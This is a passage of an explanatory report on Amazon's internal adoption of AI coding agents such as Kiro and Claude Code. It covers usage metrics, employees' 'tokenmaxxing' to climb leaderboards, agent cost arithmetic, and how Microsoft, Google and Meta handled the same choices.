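| Half in each | 4,150 | 41.5% |
| Everything in Kiro | 8,300 | 83% |

The adoption rate is 83% in every row. In the first two rows, the same 83 engineers also adopted Claude Code, so the rates for different tools can add up to well over 100%.

"Primarily using" is a claim about the share of work, so it needs evidence beyond the adoption figure. For Kiro to handle more than half of the 10,000 tasks, its 83 adopters would have to give it more than 60% of their tasks on average. They may well have done so in April, when Kiro was much easier to get for production code than Claude Code, but the spokesperson didn't say what share of tasks, code or tokens Kiro handled. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* treated adopting Kiro as relying on it when it described the 83% as engineers leaning on the tool.

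### Is 70% to 83% a trend?

The earlier figure, about 70%, counted software engineers who had used Kiro at least once in January. Amazon did not say what period the 83% covers. If "adopted" means "has ever used", the 83% can hardly fall, because engineers who stop using Kiro still count.

Suppose 70 of 100 engineers use Kiro in January. By the end of April, 13 others have started using it and 25 of the original 70 have stopped. Amazon could then truthfully report 83% adoption, although only 58 engineers still use it.

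If Amazon used the same definition in the spring as in January, the rise is real, and more than two-fifths of the engineers who had not used Kiro in January had since started. Until Amazon confirms that it did, the two figures aren't reliable evidence of a trend. Even a real rise wouldn't show that engineers preferred Kiro, and neither does the January figure. Some staff may have opened Kiro to climb KiroRank, an internal leaderboard.

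### Use inside Amazon after the rollout

Amazon does not appear to have published a later figure for how its engineers divide their work among Kiro, Claude Code and Codex. 凤凰网's *AWS连甩AI开发新品！几分钟把代码变应用，团队共享智能体记忆，神经符号AI揪出近800个Bug* (2026), a Chinese report from the December re:Invent conference, gives results for developers in Amazon's retail business, but only for AI coding tools as a group.

The closest thing to a later figure is the number of people using Kiro Crew, a program that coordinates several Kiro agents. More than 39,000 Amazon "builders" had adopted it within six months, according to Kiro's announcement in August 2026. It ran on the command-line version of Kiro, so these people were also using Kiro, at least occasionally. But the builders included people in many jobs besides engineering, and the six months began well before the May rollout, so most of them could have adopted Kiro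 Crew while Claude Code still needed clearance.

Some staff also used the program to inflate their recorded AI activity, according to a Financial Times report from May cited in The Stack's *amazon open sources its enterprise safe openclaw alike*. The number of contributors is better evidence of real interest, because writing improvements for the program takes far more effort than opening it. Nearly 500 people, about one in 80 of those who adopted it, had done so.

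Engineers therefore probably did not abandon Kiro in large numbers. Many probably moved part of their work to Claude Code, because about 1,500 employees had asked for it, engineers no longer had to apply to use it, and they could keep using Kiro for the rest. Amazon could settle the question by comparing the share of production changes that the same engineers made with each tool in April and in October.

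### Growth among customers

Amazon (2026) told investors in July that Kiro's usage had tripled from the first quarter to the second. Its first-quarter results had reported that the number of developers more than doubled. These figures can't be multiplied to get sixfold growth, because one counts developers and the other measures usage. Usage can triple without any new customers if developers give their agents longer jobs.

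Amazon published no absolute numbers with either figure and did not say whether they included its own employees. If they did, the tripling is mild evidence against a mass departure, since well over half of the second quarter came after the rollout began. Otherwise, it shows only that outside customers were still adopting Kiro.

Amazon also called Kiro "up to 50% more cost-effective than alternatives", without naming the alternatives. This could mean that Kiro does 50% more work per dollar, so a job that costs $100 elsewhere costs about $67, or that it does the same work for half the money, so the job costs $50. Because Amazon said "up to", the usual saving may be smaller under either reading.

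### From MeshClaw to Shared Kiro Crew

Three Amazon employees started Kiro Crew as a side project called MeshClaw. They wanted to give an agent a job, walk away and come back to something worth reviewing. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inspired them, but they needed a tool that met Amazon's security requirements for internal development. Amazon released Kiro Crew as open-source software in August. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) lists incident investigation, migrations and monitoring proposed code changes among the jobs Kiro Crew can continue without active supervision.

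In the online shop, an engineer could ask Kiro Crew to watch the discount fix overnight. A scheduled script would check for failed tests, which requires no model and so uses no tokens. If a test had failed, an agent would look for the cause and could hand parts of the search to other agents working in parallel. The engineer would read the results in the morning. Kiro Crew also saves corrections for later sessions. After the engineer explains that customers must be able to remove a discount code and enter it again, the next agent on that project should start with that rule.

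An agent that runs unattended overnight needs firmer limits than one an engineer is watching. Kiro Crew confines agents to a sandbox, blocks certain commands by default, hides credentials and keeps a signed log of every action. It can also require approval for individual tool requests.

*Amazon hires a Microsoft AI leader to help build its tools* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in October Amazon hired Pedram Rezaei, who had spent 20 years at Microsoft, to work on Kiro and on Quick, its AI assistant for office work. He was the latest of several Microsoft executives to join Amazon that year. The hire makes it less likely that Amazon was preparing to drop Kiro five months after rolling out Claude Code and Codex. It doesn't show that Kiro was succeeding, because companies also recruit senior people for struggling products.

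At re:Invent, AWS added Shared Kiro Crew, a version for teams. *AWS Launches Shared Kiro Crew for Coding Teams* (Lojo, 2026) reports that developers can hand an agent session to a colleague and reuse one another's review rules. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, writes that the aim is to let agents learn from each other's mistakes and successes.

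Without sharing, the lessons from one engineer's months of correcting an agent stay in that engineer's copy, and colleagues have to teach theirs again. In *Kiro Crew をチームで共有して利用できる「Shared Kiro Crew」を使ってみた*, the Japanese developer いわさ (2026) describes noticing this with a personal copy and trying the shared version as a remedy. The shared version needed a remote machine and an account with pooled credits, so Kiro's older subscriptions did not cover it. Sharing can also spread errors. If one engineer saves a wrong rule about discounts, every agent on the team may follow it until somebody notices.

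These features bring Kiro up to date more than they set it apart. LeMagIT notes that competitors are also focusing on collaboration, and that analysts and companies expect this approach to require a lot of reorganisation.

### What does an in-house tool still offer?

Amazon earns money from Kiro's customers, which may be reason enough to keep developing it. It is less clear why Amazon should use Kiro internally when its engineers can choose Claude Code.

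MeshClaw is the best example of an internal benefit. Its creators needed an agent that fitted Amazon's security rules, and they could build it on a harness that Amazon controlled. They might have built something similar with Claude Code, which other programs can also run, but they would have had to ask Anthropic for any change to the harness itself.

AWS now gives away much of the AWS knowledge that once looked like another of Kiro's advantages. Its Agent Toolkit, which also works with Claude Code and Codex, includes more than 100 packaged skills and a single tool for calling over 15,000 AWS functions, according to RedMonk's interview with AWS's Liam Greenamyre. The toolkit also lets administrators set different permissions for a person and for an agent acting on that person's behalf, one of the protections missing in the Cost Explorer interruption. Supporting other agents makes sense for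 AWS, which earns money whenever any agent starts a server, but it gives engineers one less reason to choose Kiro.

Kiro Crew ran only on Kiro at its release, but the team promised to accept integrations with other companies' coding tools, "whether or not it maps to Kiro's own product strategy". If outside developers add Claude Code, an engineer could also keep Kiro Crew and stop using Kiro's harness.

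A company that owns a harness can also try to make it use fewer tokens. In its October results, Amazon (2026) said that Strands, another AWS harness, cut the cost of agent tasks by 32% compared with other harnesses running the same models, with equal or better accuracy. This is AWS's own figure for a different product, so it doesn't establish that Kiro is cheaper than Claude Code. But it does suggest that a harness can greatly affect cost, which gives a company with tens of thousands of engineers good reason to keep people who know how to build one.

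Kiro also gives Amazon some bargaining power. If Anthropic made Claude Code worse or attached terms that Amazon disliked, Amazon could move its engineers back to Kiro, which would be much easier if most of them had already installed and used it. An 83% adoption rate therefore helps Amazon even if many of those engineers do most of their work in other tools.

### How independent is Kiro?

That bargaining power is much weaker when the dispute is over models. Kiro relies largely on Claude, so Anthropic supplies the most important part of a product that competes with its own. Anthropic sets the price of its models, decides when to retire them, and can train new ones to work especially well with Claude Code.

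Amazon has more alternatives than when it recommended Kiro to its engineers. In November 2025, the Kiro team listed two models for the new command-line version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, along with "Auto", which chooses a model for the user. A year later, engineers could also pick models from OpenAI, xAI and several open-weight developers.

Auto probably matters more than the longer list of models, because when engineers let Kiro choose, Amazon can send their requests to a different supplier without persuading anyone to switch. It can't do that for engineers who insist on Claude. Amazon has not published Claude's share of Kiro's requests, so outsiders can't tell how much the company still depends on Claude.

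Andy Jassy expects the choice of model to matter less. In October he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Jassy has an interest in this view, because Bedrock is more valuable to customers who want several models. If he is right, Kiro could replace Claude for nearly everything. But the remaining 5% might include the hardest programming tasks, where engineers care most about having the best model.

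Amazon had a small test of its dependence on Anthropic when the US export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026. Amazon's second-quarter results don't mention the withdrawal or any effect on Kiro, but a modest effect would not have shown in them. Assuming otherwise even use through the quarter, a 10% fall in Kiro's usage over the last 19 of its 91 days would have lowered the quarterly total by about 2%, which would be hard to notice beside a tripling.

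The test was also easy, because few teams can have come to depend on the models in the three days Bedrock had offered them, and the order did not cover the older Claude models Kiro was already using. Losing every Claude model at once would be a much harder test. Amazon could then send Kiro's requests to OpenAI's models, or its engineers could switch to Codex.

OpenAI's models would protect Amazon in a dispute with Anthropic, but would offer less protection against the US government, which could restrict them in the same way. Open-weight models are safer, because a developer can't take back a copy that AWS has downloaded. The government could still forbid AWS from offering them, and Amazon's engineers would have to accept anything the models did worse than Claude.

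## How did Amazon measure and pay for its engineers' use of AI?

Amazon had to pay for the tokens its engineers used, whichever harness and model they chose. In early 2026, it also began counting those tokens as a sign of whether engineers were using AI. Managers could therefore disagree about whether a high count showed progress or waste.

### The 80% target

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. The host introducing a talk by Tim Cochran, who studied AI adoption at Amazon, said the company had 100,000 developers. If that figure is right, the target meant more than 80,000 developers using AI each week.

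Amazon has not published what counts as use, so this target, like the Kiro adoption figures, may count one question a week the same as constant use. Managers can use such a figure to see how many people avoid AI, but not how much everyone else gets out of it. Asking a question just to meet the target would waste little money, because one question usually costs a few cents at most.

Amazon's retail business had a separate goal for 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, which broadly means organising the work around agents. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained in April. About 60% of the teams had made the change by February, so at least 420 more needed to do so to meet the goal. Amazon also expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold within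 the year.

The retail business tracked how many engineers used AI each month, how often each engineer deployed code, and how likely they were to recommend the tools. It also counted "Value Deriving Events", in which an engineer generated something with an AI tool or gave feedback. These events did not necessarily produce value, since an engineer can generate code and then delete it.

Early in 2026, Amazon also began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards and posted statistics for whole teams. By May, it had restricted access to each person's figures to that employee and managers.

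### Needless work in MeshClaw

On May 12, the day Amazon had planned to open Codex to its staff, the Financial Times reported that some employees were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. People in the industry call this tokenmaxxing. The employees used MeshClaw, an internal agent program that Amazon later released as Kiro Crew. It suited this purpose because it could work unattended, sort email, use Slack and start code deployments.

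One employee told the newspaper, "There is just so much pressure to use these tools." Another said that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives" and that some colleagues were very competitive about it. The employees mostly described what others did, and nobody gave a number, so the report doesn't show how common the practice was. Amazon replied that MeshClaw let "thousands of Amazonians" automate repetitive tasks every day. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because other employees could still waste tokens with it.

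Amazon had told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, and it discouraged managers from judging performance by them. Several employees believed managers were watching the numbers anyway. Limiting access to the statistics ended the open competition between colleagues, but managers could still see them.

Amazon employees described pressure to use AI, not orders to waste it, so Fortune (2026) overstated their accounts when it wrote that they were tokenmaxxing at their boss's request. Fortune acknowledged that it was unclear whether heavy use earned anyone more than "brownie points".

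Pointless tasks can cause damage as well as cost money, because an agent that can deploy code can break something while doing them. Several employees worried about giving an agent permission to act on their behalf, and one said MeshClaw's default security setup "terrifies me".

### The end of KiroRank

Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity in Kiro, in the last week of May. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the date as May 29. MeshClaw's needless tasks probably raised people's KiroRank scores if MeshClaw ran on the command-line version of Kiro, as its successor did.

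Dave Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo, told staff that week, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and asked them to use it to solve problems for customers and the business. Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026) confirmed the remark. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Treadwell said that people had created the leaderboard with "good intentions" but that padded token use had pushed up costs.

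The internal closing notice said the dashboard and its badges had been meant to make people aware of what AI could do, and that the project had reached its goal now that AI tools were in wide use. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cost and cheating. Treadwell's remarks support the cost explanation. The notice may still be accurate, because a leaderboard meant to get people started with AI has little use once most of them are using it.

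An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that a group of employees had built KiroRank as an informal tracker and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". The company said in a statement that "the beta dashboard was not a formal or approved tool". Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that Amazon also said it neither required teams to use AI nor treated usage as a performance metric. Amazon did monitor tokens to understand costs.

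Although KiroRank began informally, people throughout the company could see it, and high scorers earned badges called PhoneTool awards. In June, the journalist Casey Newton asked Matt Garman about the leaderboards for Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Garman called them "a way of pushing people" towards AI-native work and did not say that employees had built them on their own. He may have meant the token leaderboards in general, which Amazon did run, rather than KiroRank in particular.

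One employee's account also casts doubt on the assurance about performance reviews. This person said they had deliberately boosted their ranking after being told in a review that they weren't using AI enough. They automated prompts unrelated to their job and told 404 Media, in a quotation that Tech Newsday repeats, that maximising the output was "the most fun I’ve had at work". A single anonymous account can't show what managers did across Amazon. But if a manager brings up AI use in a review, the employee will conclude that it counts, even if no official formula includes it.

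### Why a target spoils a measure

What happened is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. It holds when people can raise the number more easily than they can do the work it is meant to measure.

Suppose three engineers use agents only when it helps. In a month, Ana finishes 20 tasks with 200 million tokens, Ben finishes 10 with 100 million, and Chloe finishes 2 with 20 million. Ranking them by tokens gives the same order as ranking them by tasks finished. Then their company publishes the token ranking, and Chloe sets an agent to repeat a pointless 100-step job every 15 minutes from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, each run uses 10.1 million tokens and the night's 48 runs use about 485 million. Chloe now ranks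 first, ahead of Ana, without having done any more useful work.

Ana's token count is still accurate, but a manager can no longer learn much from it, because the total doesn't show which tokens were used for useful work. The manager now knows less about the honest employees as well as the dishonest one.

Counting tokens can also make good work look bad. An engineer who writes a clear request might finish a repair in 10 steps and 110,000 tokens, while one who writes a careless request might need 100 steps and 10.1 million tokens, and so score about 92 times as high. Better models cause the same problem. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that the new model typically needs far fewer tokens than its predecessor for the same work, so a team that upgraded would appear to be using AI less.

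The 80% target is less harmful in this respect because a developer can cheat on it by asking just one unnecessary question a week, while a leaderboard encourages developers to keep asking more to raise their rank.

Lichtenberg compares KiroRank with the benchmarks that companies use to rank AI agents. AWS researchers found that server settings, such as how long a program waits before giving up, could shift benchmark scores by 5 to 10 percentage points with no change in the model. These shifts can happen without cheating, but a company that wants a high score has a reason to choose settings that raise it.

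### Counting deployments instead

Amazon turned to a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. A deployment is a release of code into live use. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes the measure as tracking useful AI-generated code. Amazon has not published the formula, so outsiders don't know how Amazon decides which code is useful or what "normalised" adjusts for.

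AWS has described a related measure, "normalized commit velocity", which is the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) per developer per week, adjusted for team size and the complexity of the codebase. According to HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, it rose about twentyfold for the six engineers in the rebuilding project that Garman described at re:Invent.

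Even for this one team, the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Garman's figures imply a 36-fold improvement on the original 18-month plan. AWS's text gives the plan as 12 to 18 months, and the lower end would reduce the improvement to 24-fold. None of these figures measures how well the new system runs.

Deployments are harder to fake than tokens, because code normally has to pass tests and a review before release. But engineers can still raise most such counts without helping anyone:

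| What managers count | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Developers using AI each week | Ask one question |
| Tokens | Leave an agent running overnight |
| Lines of code | Accept long code where short code would do |
| Deployments per engineer | Split one change into five |

A company can adjust for the size of each change to discourage engineers from splitting changes into smaller ones, and Amazon may do so. Adjusting for harm is harder, because a release that causes an outage, as one did on March 5, adds to a simple count of deployments just as any other release does.

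Garman said that Amazon had "quickly changed to measuring some other outputs" but still counted tokens. "You get what you measure," he told Platformer. He thought the problem had been much worse at other companies than at Amazon.

### What one agent task costs

Amazon still needed the token counts because tokens cost money. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so the model processes 10.1 million tokens in a 100-step task whose conversation ends at only 200,000 tokens.

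The price depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Without caching, the 10.1 million input tokens cost $20.20. About 98% of that input is text the model has already processed at an earlier step. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, and the rest comes from files, commands and error messages, its 50,000 output tokens cost another $0.50.

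Prompt caching makes that repeated text much cheaper. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, which comes to $2.50 per million tokens for Sonnet 5.5. Reading it back costs only $0.10 per million, according to Anthropic's current price list. At each step, the agent reads the old conversation from the cache and stores the 2,000 new tokens:

| Part of the bill for 100 steps | Without caching | With caching |
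|---|---|---|
| Repeated conversation, 9.9 million tokens | $19.80 | $0.99 |
| New input, 200,000 tokens | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Output, 50,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $20.70 | $1.99 |

Caching cuts the bill by about 90%, but it saves less on short tasks because there is less to repeat. A ten-step task costs about $0.27 without caching and $0.11 with it.

For a task of *n* steps, where each step adds *k* tokens and the model writes *m* of them, the cost with caching is

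*rkn*(*n* − 1)/2 + *wkn* + *omn*

where *r*, *w* and *o* are the prices per token for reading from the cache, writing to it and producing output. The first term still grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching makes it 20 times smaller but doesn't remove it. With these prices, rereading the conversation accounts for half the bill at about 100 steps and for most of it in any longer task. Starting a new conversation for each separate job therefore saves money even when caching works perfectly.

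Each read renews the cache for another five minutes, so an agent that works steadily keeps it. But if an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a command near the end of the task, the cache expires. The service then has to store the 200,000 tokens again for about $0.50, when reading them from the cache would have cost $0.02.

These prices are recent. Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads when Anthropic released it on September 28, and *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had halved this price by October 7. Before the cut, the same task would have cost $2.98. *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 has a list price of $4 for input and $20 for output. On that model, every item in the table doubles and the task costs $3.98.

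If each of 100,000 developers ran one such task on Sonnet every working day, the monthly cost would be about $4 million with caching and $41 million without it. Chloe's 48 pointless runs would cost about $96 a night, or $1.9 million if 1,000 people did the same for 20 nights.

Amazon's own cost per token is not public. It probably differs from the list price, but when capacity is short, the list price is a reasonable estimate of the revenue Amazon loses by using a token itself instead of selling it to a customer.

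Garman compared tokens with rented servers, which Amazon's engineers may start when they need them. They don't launch 10,000 just to test whether they can, because they would see the bill. Garman wanted them to treat tokens the same way, with "some guardrails", and to stop choosing the best model for every job. In June Garman said Sonnet or even the smaller Haiku was good enough to generate code, and that people should save Opus 4.8 for planning and harder reasoning.

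This advice is sensible, but it works only if engineers can see what they spend. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times in July, "It’s difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs," according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* lists Amazon with Adobe, Atlassian and other companies whose leaked material showed attempts to hold down AI costs.

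### The $1.8 million data job

At a staff meeting on July 28, senior engineers described several AI projects that had gone far over budget, calling the mistakes "catastrophically expensive". The most expensive was a failed deployment that used Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings in Amazon's store. It cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget and went unnoticed for about five months.

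it-daily's *Amazon burns through $1.8 million on failed Claude project* gives $1.8 million as the total cost, 860% more than the budget. The total was therefore 9.6 times the budget, so the budget was $187,500 ($1.8 million ÷ 9.6) and the overspend was about $1.61 million. If the $1.8 million were only the overspend, the budget would have been similar, at about $209,000.

The overspending came from an automated data job that sent records to a model in bulk, not from engineers using Claude Code. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* wrongly calls it a coding task in the headline, though the article describes the job correctly. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* reports that the unplanned spending came from attempts to move tasks from conventional programming to AI models. The dates also rule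 out the May rollout as the cause. If the overspending took five months to detect and engineers presented it on July 28, it began by the end of February at the latest.

The meeting covered two smaller cases. A financial auditing tool cost about $541,000 more than planned, and a system meant to shorten delivery times cost $134,000 more. The reports don't include budgets for these, so the percentage overruns can't be calculated.

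The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* explains why such mistakes have become expensive. Faulty conventional code often crashes and gets noticed, but a badly configured AI job can keep running and return plausible answers, so the first sign of trouble may be the monthly bill. As general examples, the article suggests a program that keeps resending the same prompt, or a job that someone ran on the whole catalogue instead of a sample. Amazon has not said what went wrong.

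A small planning error would have been enough to put the job far over budget. If comparing one author with one listing takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, each comparison costs $0.003 at Sonnet 5.5's prices, and $187,500 pays for 62.5 million comparisons. If someone planned for one candidate listing per author and the program checked ten, the job would go 900% over budget without producing an error message. Engineers may not be used to counting these extra comparisons, because an ordinary program could make them for almost nothing.

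The Next Web points out that AWS sells ways to cut such bills. Bedrock processes large batches at half price, and Haiku then cost a third as much as the Sonnet model Amazon had used. Even with Haiku at batch prices, the same number of tokens would have cost $300,000, which is 60% over budget. Haiku 5.5, which costs 90% less than Haiku 4.5, would now bring the bill within budget if the job's prompts were short, but nobody would have learned from a lower price that the job was doing far more than they had planned.

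If the job spent the $1.8 million evenly over five months, it used about $12,000 a day and exhausted its budget on day 16. An automatic spending limit would have stopped it then and saved the other $1.61 million. Amazon's engineers were working on automated limits and real-time spending tracking, according to TechSpot.

Amazon objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples where teams are learning from one another". Tom's Hardware attributes this quote to the internal presentation, but PYMNTS attributes another part of the same statement to a spokesperson, who is a more plausible source for a complaint about press coverage. The three overspends are small, as Amazon says, totaling about $2.3 million, or roughly 0.004% of one month's revenue. It is less clear whether they are isolated. Engineers picked these cases to warn their colleagues, so these were probably among the worst overspends,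 but Amazon may have missed others because its staff struggle to find out what AI costs.

Articles about Amazon's costs sometimes include a much larger figure, $500 million. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a company that accidentally spent that much on Claude in one month. The figure comes from Axios, which did not name the company, so it is not evidence of what Amazon spent.

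### The October 2026 guideline

On October 27, Amazon published its revised guideline for software engineers, along with a memo about how to measure their use of AI. In the memo, Amazon's engineering leaders called token counts, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". They warned that using these measures as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated, and wrote that tokenmaxxing was "at odds with frugality", one of Amazon's leadership principles.

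They kept the measures, however, writing that usage and similar figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that they expected this to continue for some time. They explained that the teams that have embraced AI most, which they call "frontier teams", are delivering more, while teams and individuals that don't adopt it are falling behind (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

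A flawed measure can still correlate with good results. Token counts ranked the three engineers correctly before Chloe's pointless overnight runs. But the leaders published no figures for the correlation and did not say which outputs they had compared. If they compared token use with code changes, they compared one flawed measure with another. It is also unclear whether using AI caused the better results, because strong teams may have adopted it earlier and would have delivered more than other teams even without it.

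Even a strong correlation is a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose the correlation between engineers' token use and their useful output is 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. A manager who picks two engineers at random and assumes the heavier user is more productive will be wrong one time in three. An average over hundreds of engineers is much more reliable, so the figures are better suited to tracking a division than to deciding a promotion.

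The leaders nevertheless wrote that it was appropriate for engineers to use the measures "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the leaders did not say whether Amazon uses the measures in formal reviews or promotions. In May, Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in evaluations. An engineer who reads both statements could reasonably decide to keep their token count high in case it matters.

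The advice to managers is better. They should look at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why people there aren't using AI effectively, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. The second check should catch tokenmaxxing, because someone like Chloe would have a very high token count and very little finished work. But it depends on managers being able to recognise useful work, and Amazon began counting tokens because that was difficult.

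Terkowitz and the other leaders also gave engineers an explicit way to say no to AI tools. If current tools don't help with an engineer's work, they wrote, that is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should write down why and take it to their manager. An engineer who does this still has a low usage figure, and whether that figure harms them depends on what the manager does with the explanation.

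## How have other large companies chosen coding agents?

Microsoft, Google and Meta each faced a choice like Amazon's, because each makes a coding agent and employs engineers who wanted to use another company's. Most other large companies only buy these tools, and for several of them the hardest decision in 2026 was how much to spend.

### Microsoft

Microsoft asked its engineers to try Claude Code alongside GitHub Copilot, but gave only some of them access to Claude Code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), by Microsoft employees Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, describes a managed programme that provided it to particular divisions and individuals from late 2025, including nearly everyone in two large divisions. Other engineers could use Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's agent, which Microsoft had before its general release on February 25, 2026.

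Soon after April 29, Microsoft announced internally that Claude Code licences would end for most engineers in about a month, and told those affected to move to Copilot CLI. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, reported on May 22, citing The Verge, that Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its direct licences. Amazon began its rollout in the first week of May, at almost the same time as Microsoft was moving most engineers off Claude Code.

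Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't give Microsoft's reason for ending the licences. Angelo treats the decision as a sign of how expensive AI has become, and cost probably mattered. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported in October that Microsoft was one of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers and was trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude.

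But cost doesn't fully explain a move to Copilot CLI, because GitHub Copilot also runs Claude models. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Copilot, mostly with Claude Opus, to write their analysis code and draft their paper. An engineer who gave up Claude Code could keep using the same model through Copilot CLI, and Microsoft would still have to pay for the tokens. Microsoft may have saved on licence fees, or Copilot may have used fewer tokens per task, but neither figure is public.

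Microsoft also had a product to defend. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Orosz in November that Copilot began by completing lines of code and later matched Cursor's agent. Then Anthropic's model made the command line the natural place to work, and within about six months the traditional code editor "kind of faded away" (Constantin, 2026, *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella*). Microsoft responded with Copilot CLI, which needed users, and began steering engineers to it about two months after its general release. Amazon had recommended Kiro a week after Kiro's general release.

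Quality is a third possible reason. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks using one of the tools with the same engineer's weeks without it. Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks with Claude Code and 24.9% more in weeks with Copilot CLI. This surprised the researchers, because public comparisons generally favoured Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different jobs, or that Microsoft had adapted Copilot CLI to how its own staff work.

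The comparison is weak evidence that Copilot CLI was the better agent. Microsoft had handed out Claude Code partly by division, so the two groups probably worked on different products. The researchers also acknowledge that their employer owns GitHub. The paper came out in July, so it doesn't show what managers knew when they decided to end the licences.

### Google

In April 2026, most Google employees could not use Claude Code or Codex. The Bloomberg report *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (The Star, 2026) gives security as the reason. A former employee said that staff with a business case could request an exception. Amazon had a similar but looser clearance rule, which left engineers free to use Claude Code for prototypes.

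Several teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did use Claude Code, including people working on Gemini, Google's own family of models. Gemini's code must be among Google's most sensitive, so security can't have been the only factor in who got an exception. DeepMind may have had tighter controls than other departments. It also had more bargaining power. According to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), somebody proposed settling the dispute by taking Claude away from everyone, and several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave.

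A former Google employee told Bloomberg that the company took employees' use of AI into account in performance reviews, but that engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into limits on computing capacity. The tools were also spread across half a dozen products. Kathy Korevec, who had run one of them, wrote after leaving for OpenAI that she had often seen "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways". At the time, Google was bringing its internal coding tools together under one name, Antigravity.

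Google opened Claude to all its engineers in September. 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, says they could use Claude Opus 5 inside Antigravity, with a quota for each person. A Google spokesperson said that Gemini remained the main model for internal development and that outside models were for specialised uses. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*, sees the change as part of a wider move towards using models from several companies.

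Google therefore allowed an outside model but kept its own harness. Amazon was in much the same position in November 2025, when its engineers had Claude models in Kiro but many also wanted Claude Code. Google's engineers may ask for Claude Code next, or they may be satisfied if their complaint was about Gemini. 凤凰网 reports that some were frustrated with Gemini's limitations, and that a recent Gemini release still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at coding.

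The reports don't give the size of the quotas, so it is hard to judge how much changed. The quotas might let an engineer get a useful second opinion from Claude on five hard problems a week, or use it all day as a real alternative to Gemini.

### Meta

Meta let its staff use outside agents heavily before trying to cut back. In April 2026, an employee-built leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 who used the most tokens. Orosz reports that Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. Engineers told Orosz that much of this was waste. Meta removed the leaderboard soon after The Information wrote about it.

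Orosz calculates that Meta's tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. That is probably too high, because Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens at the time and caching makes most of an agent's input much cheaper. Orosz also expected Meta to have a discount, but thought the bill could still exceed $100 million.

In June, The Information reported that Meta had set strict limits on Claude Code and Codex in one division, applied AI engineering. Meta was worried about distillation, training one model on another's output so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The division was building Meta's own coding tools. If its engineers used Claude to prepare training material, Claude's output could accidentally end up in Meta's model, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care*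 (2026). In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks and warned of "serious escalations with partner companies".

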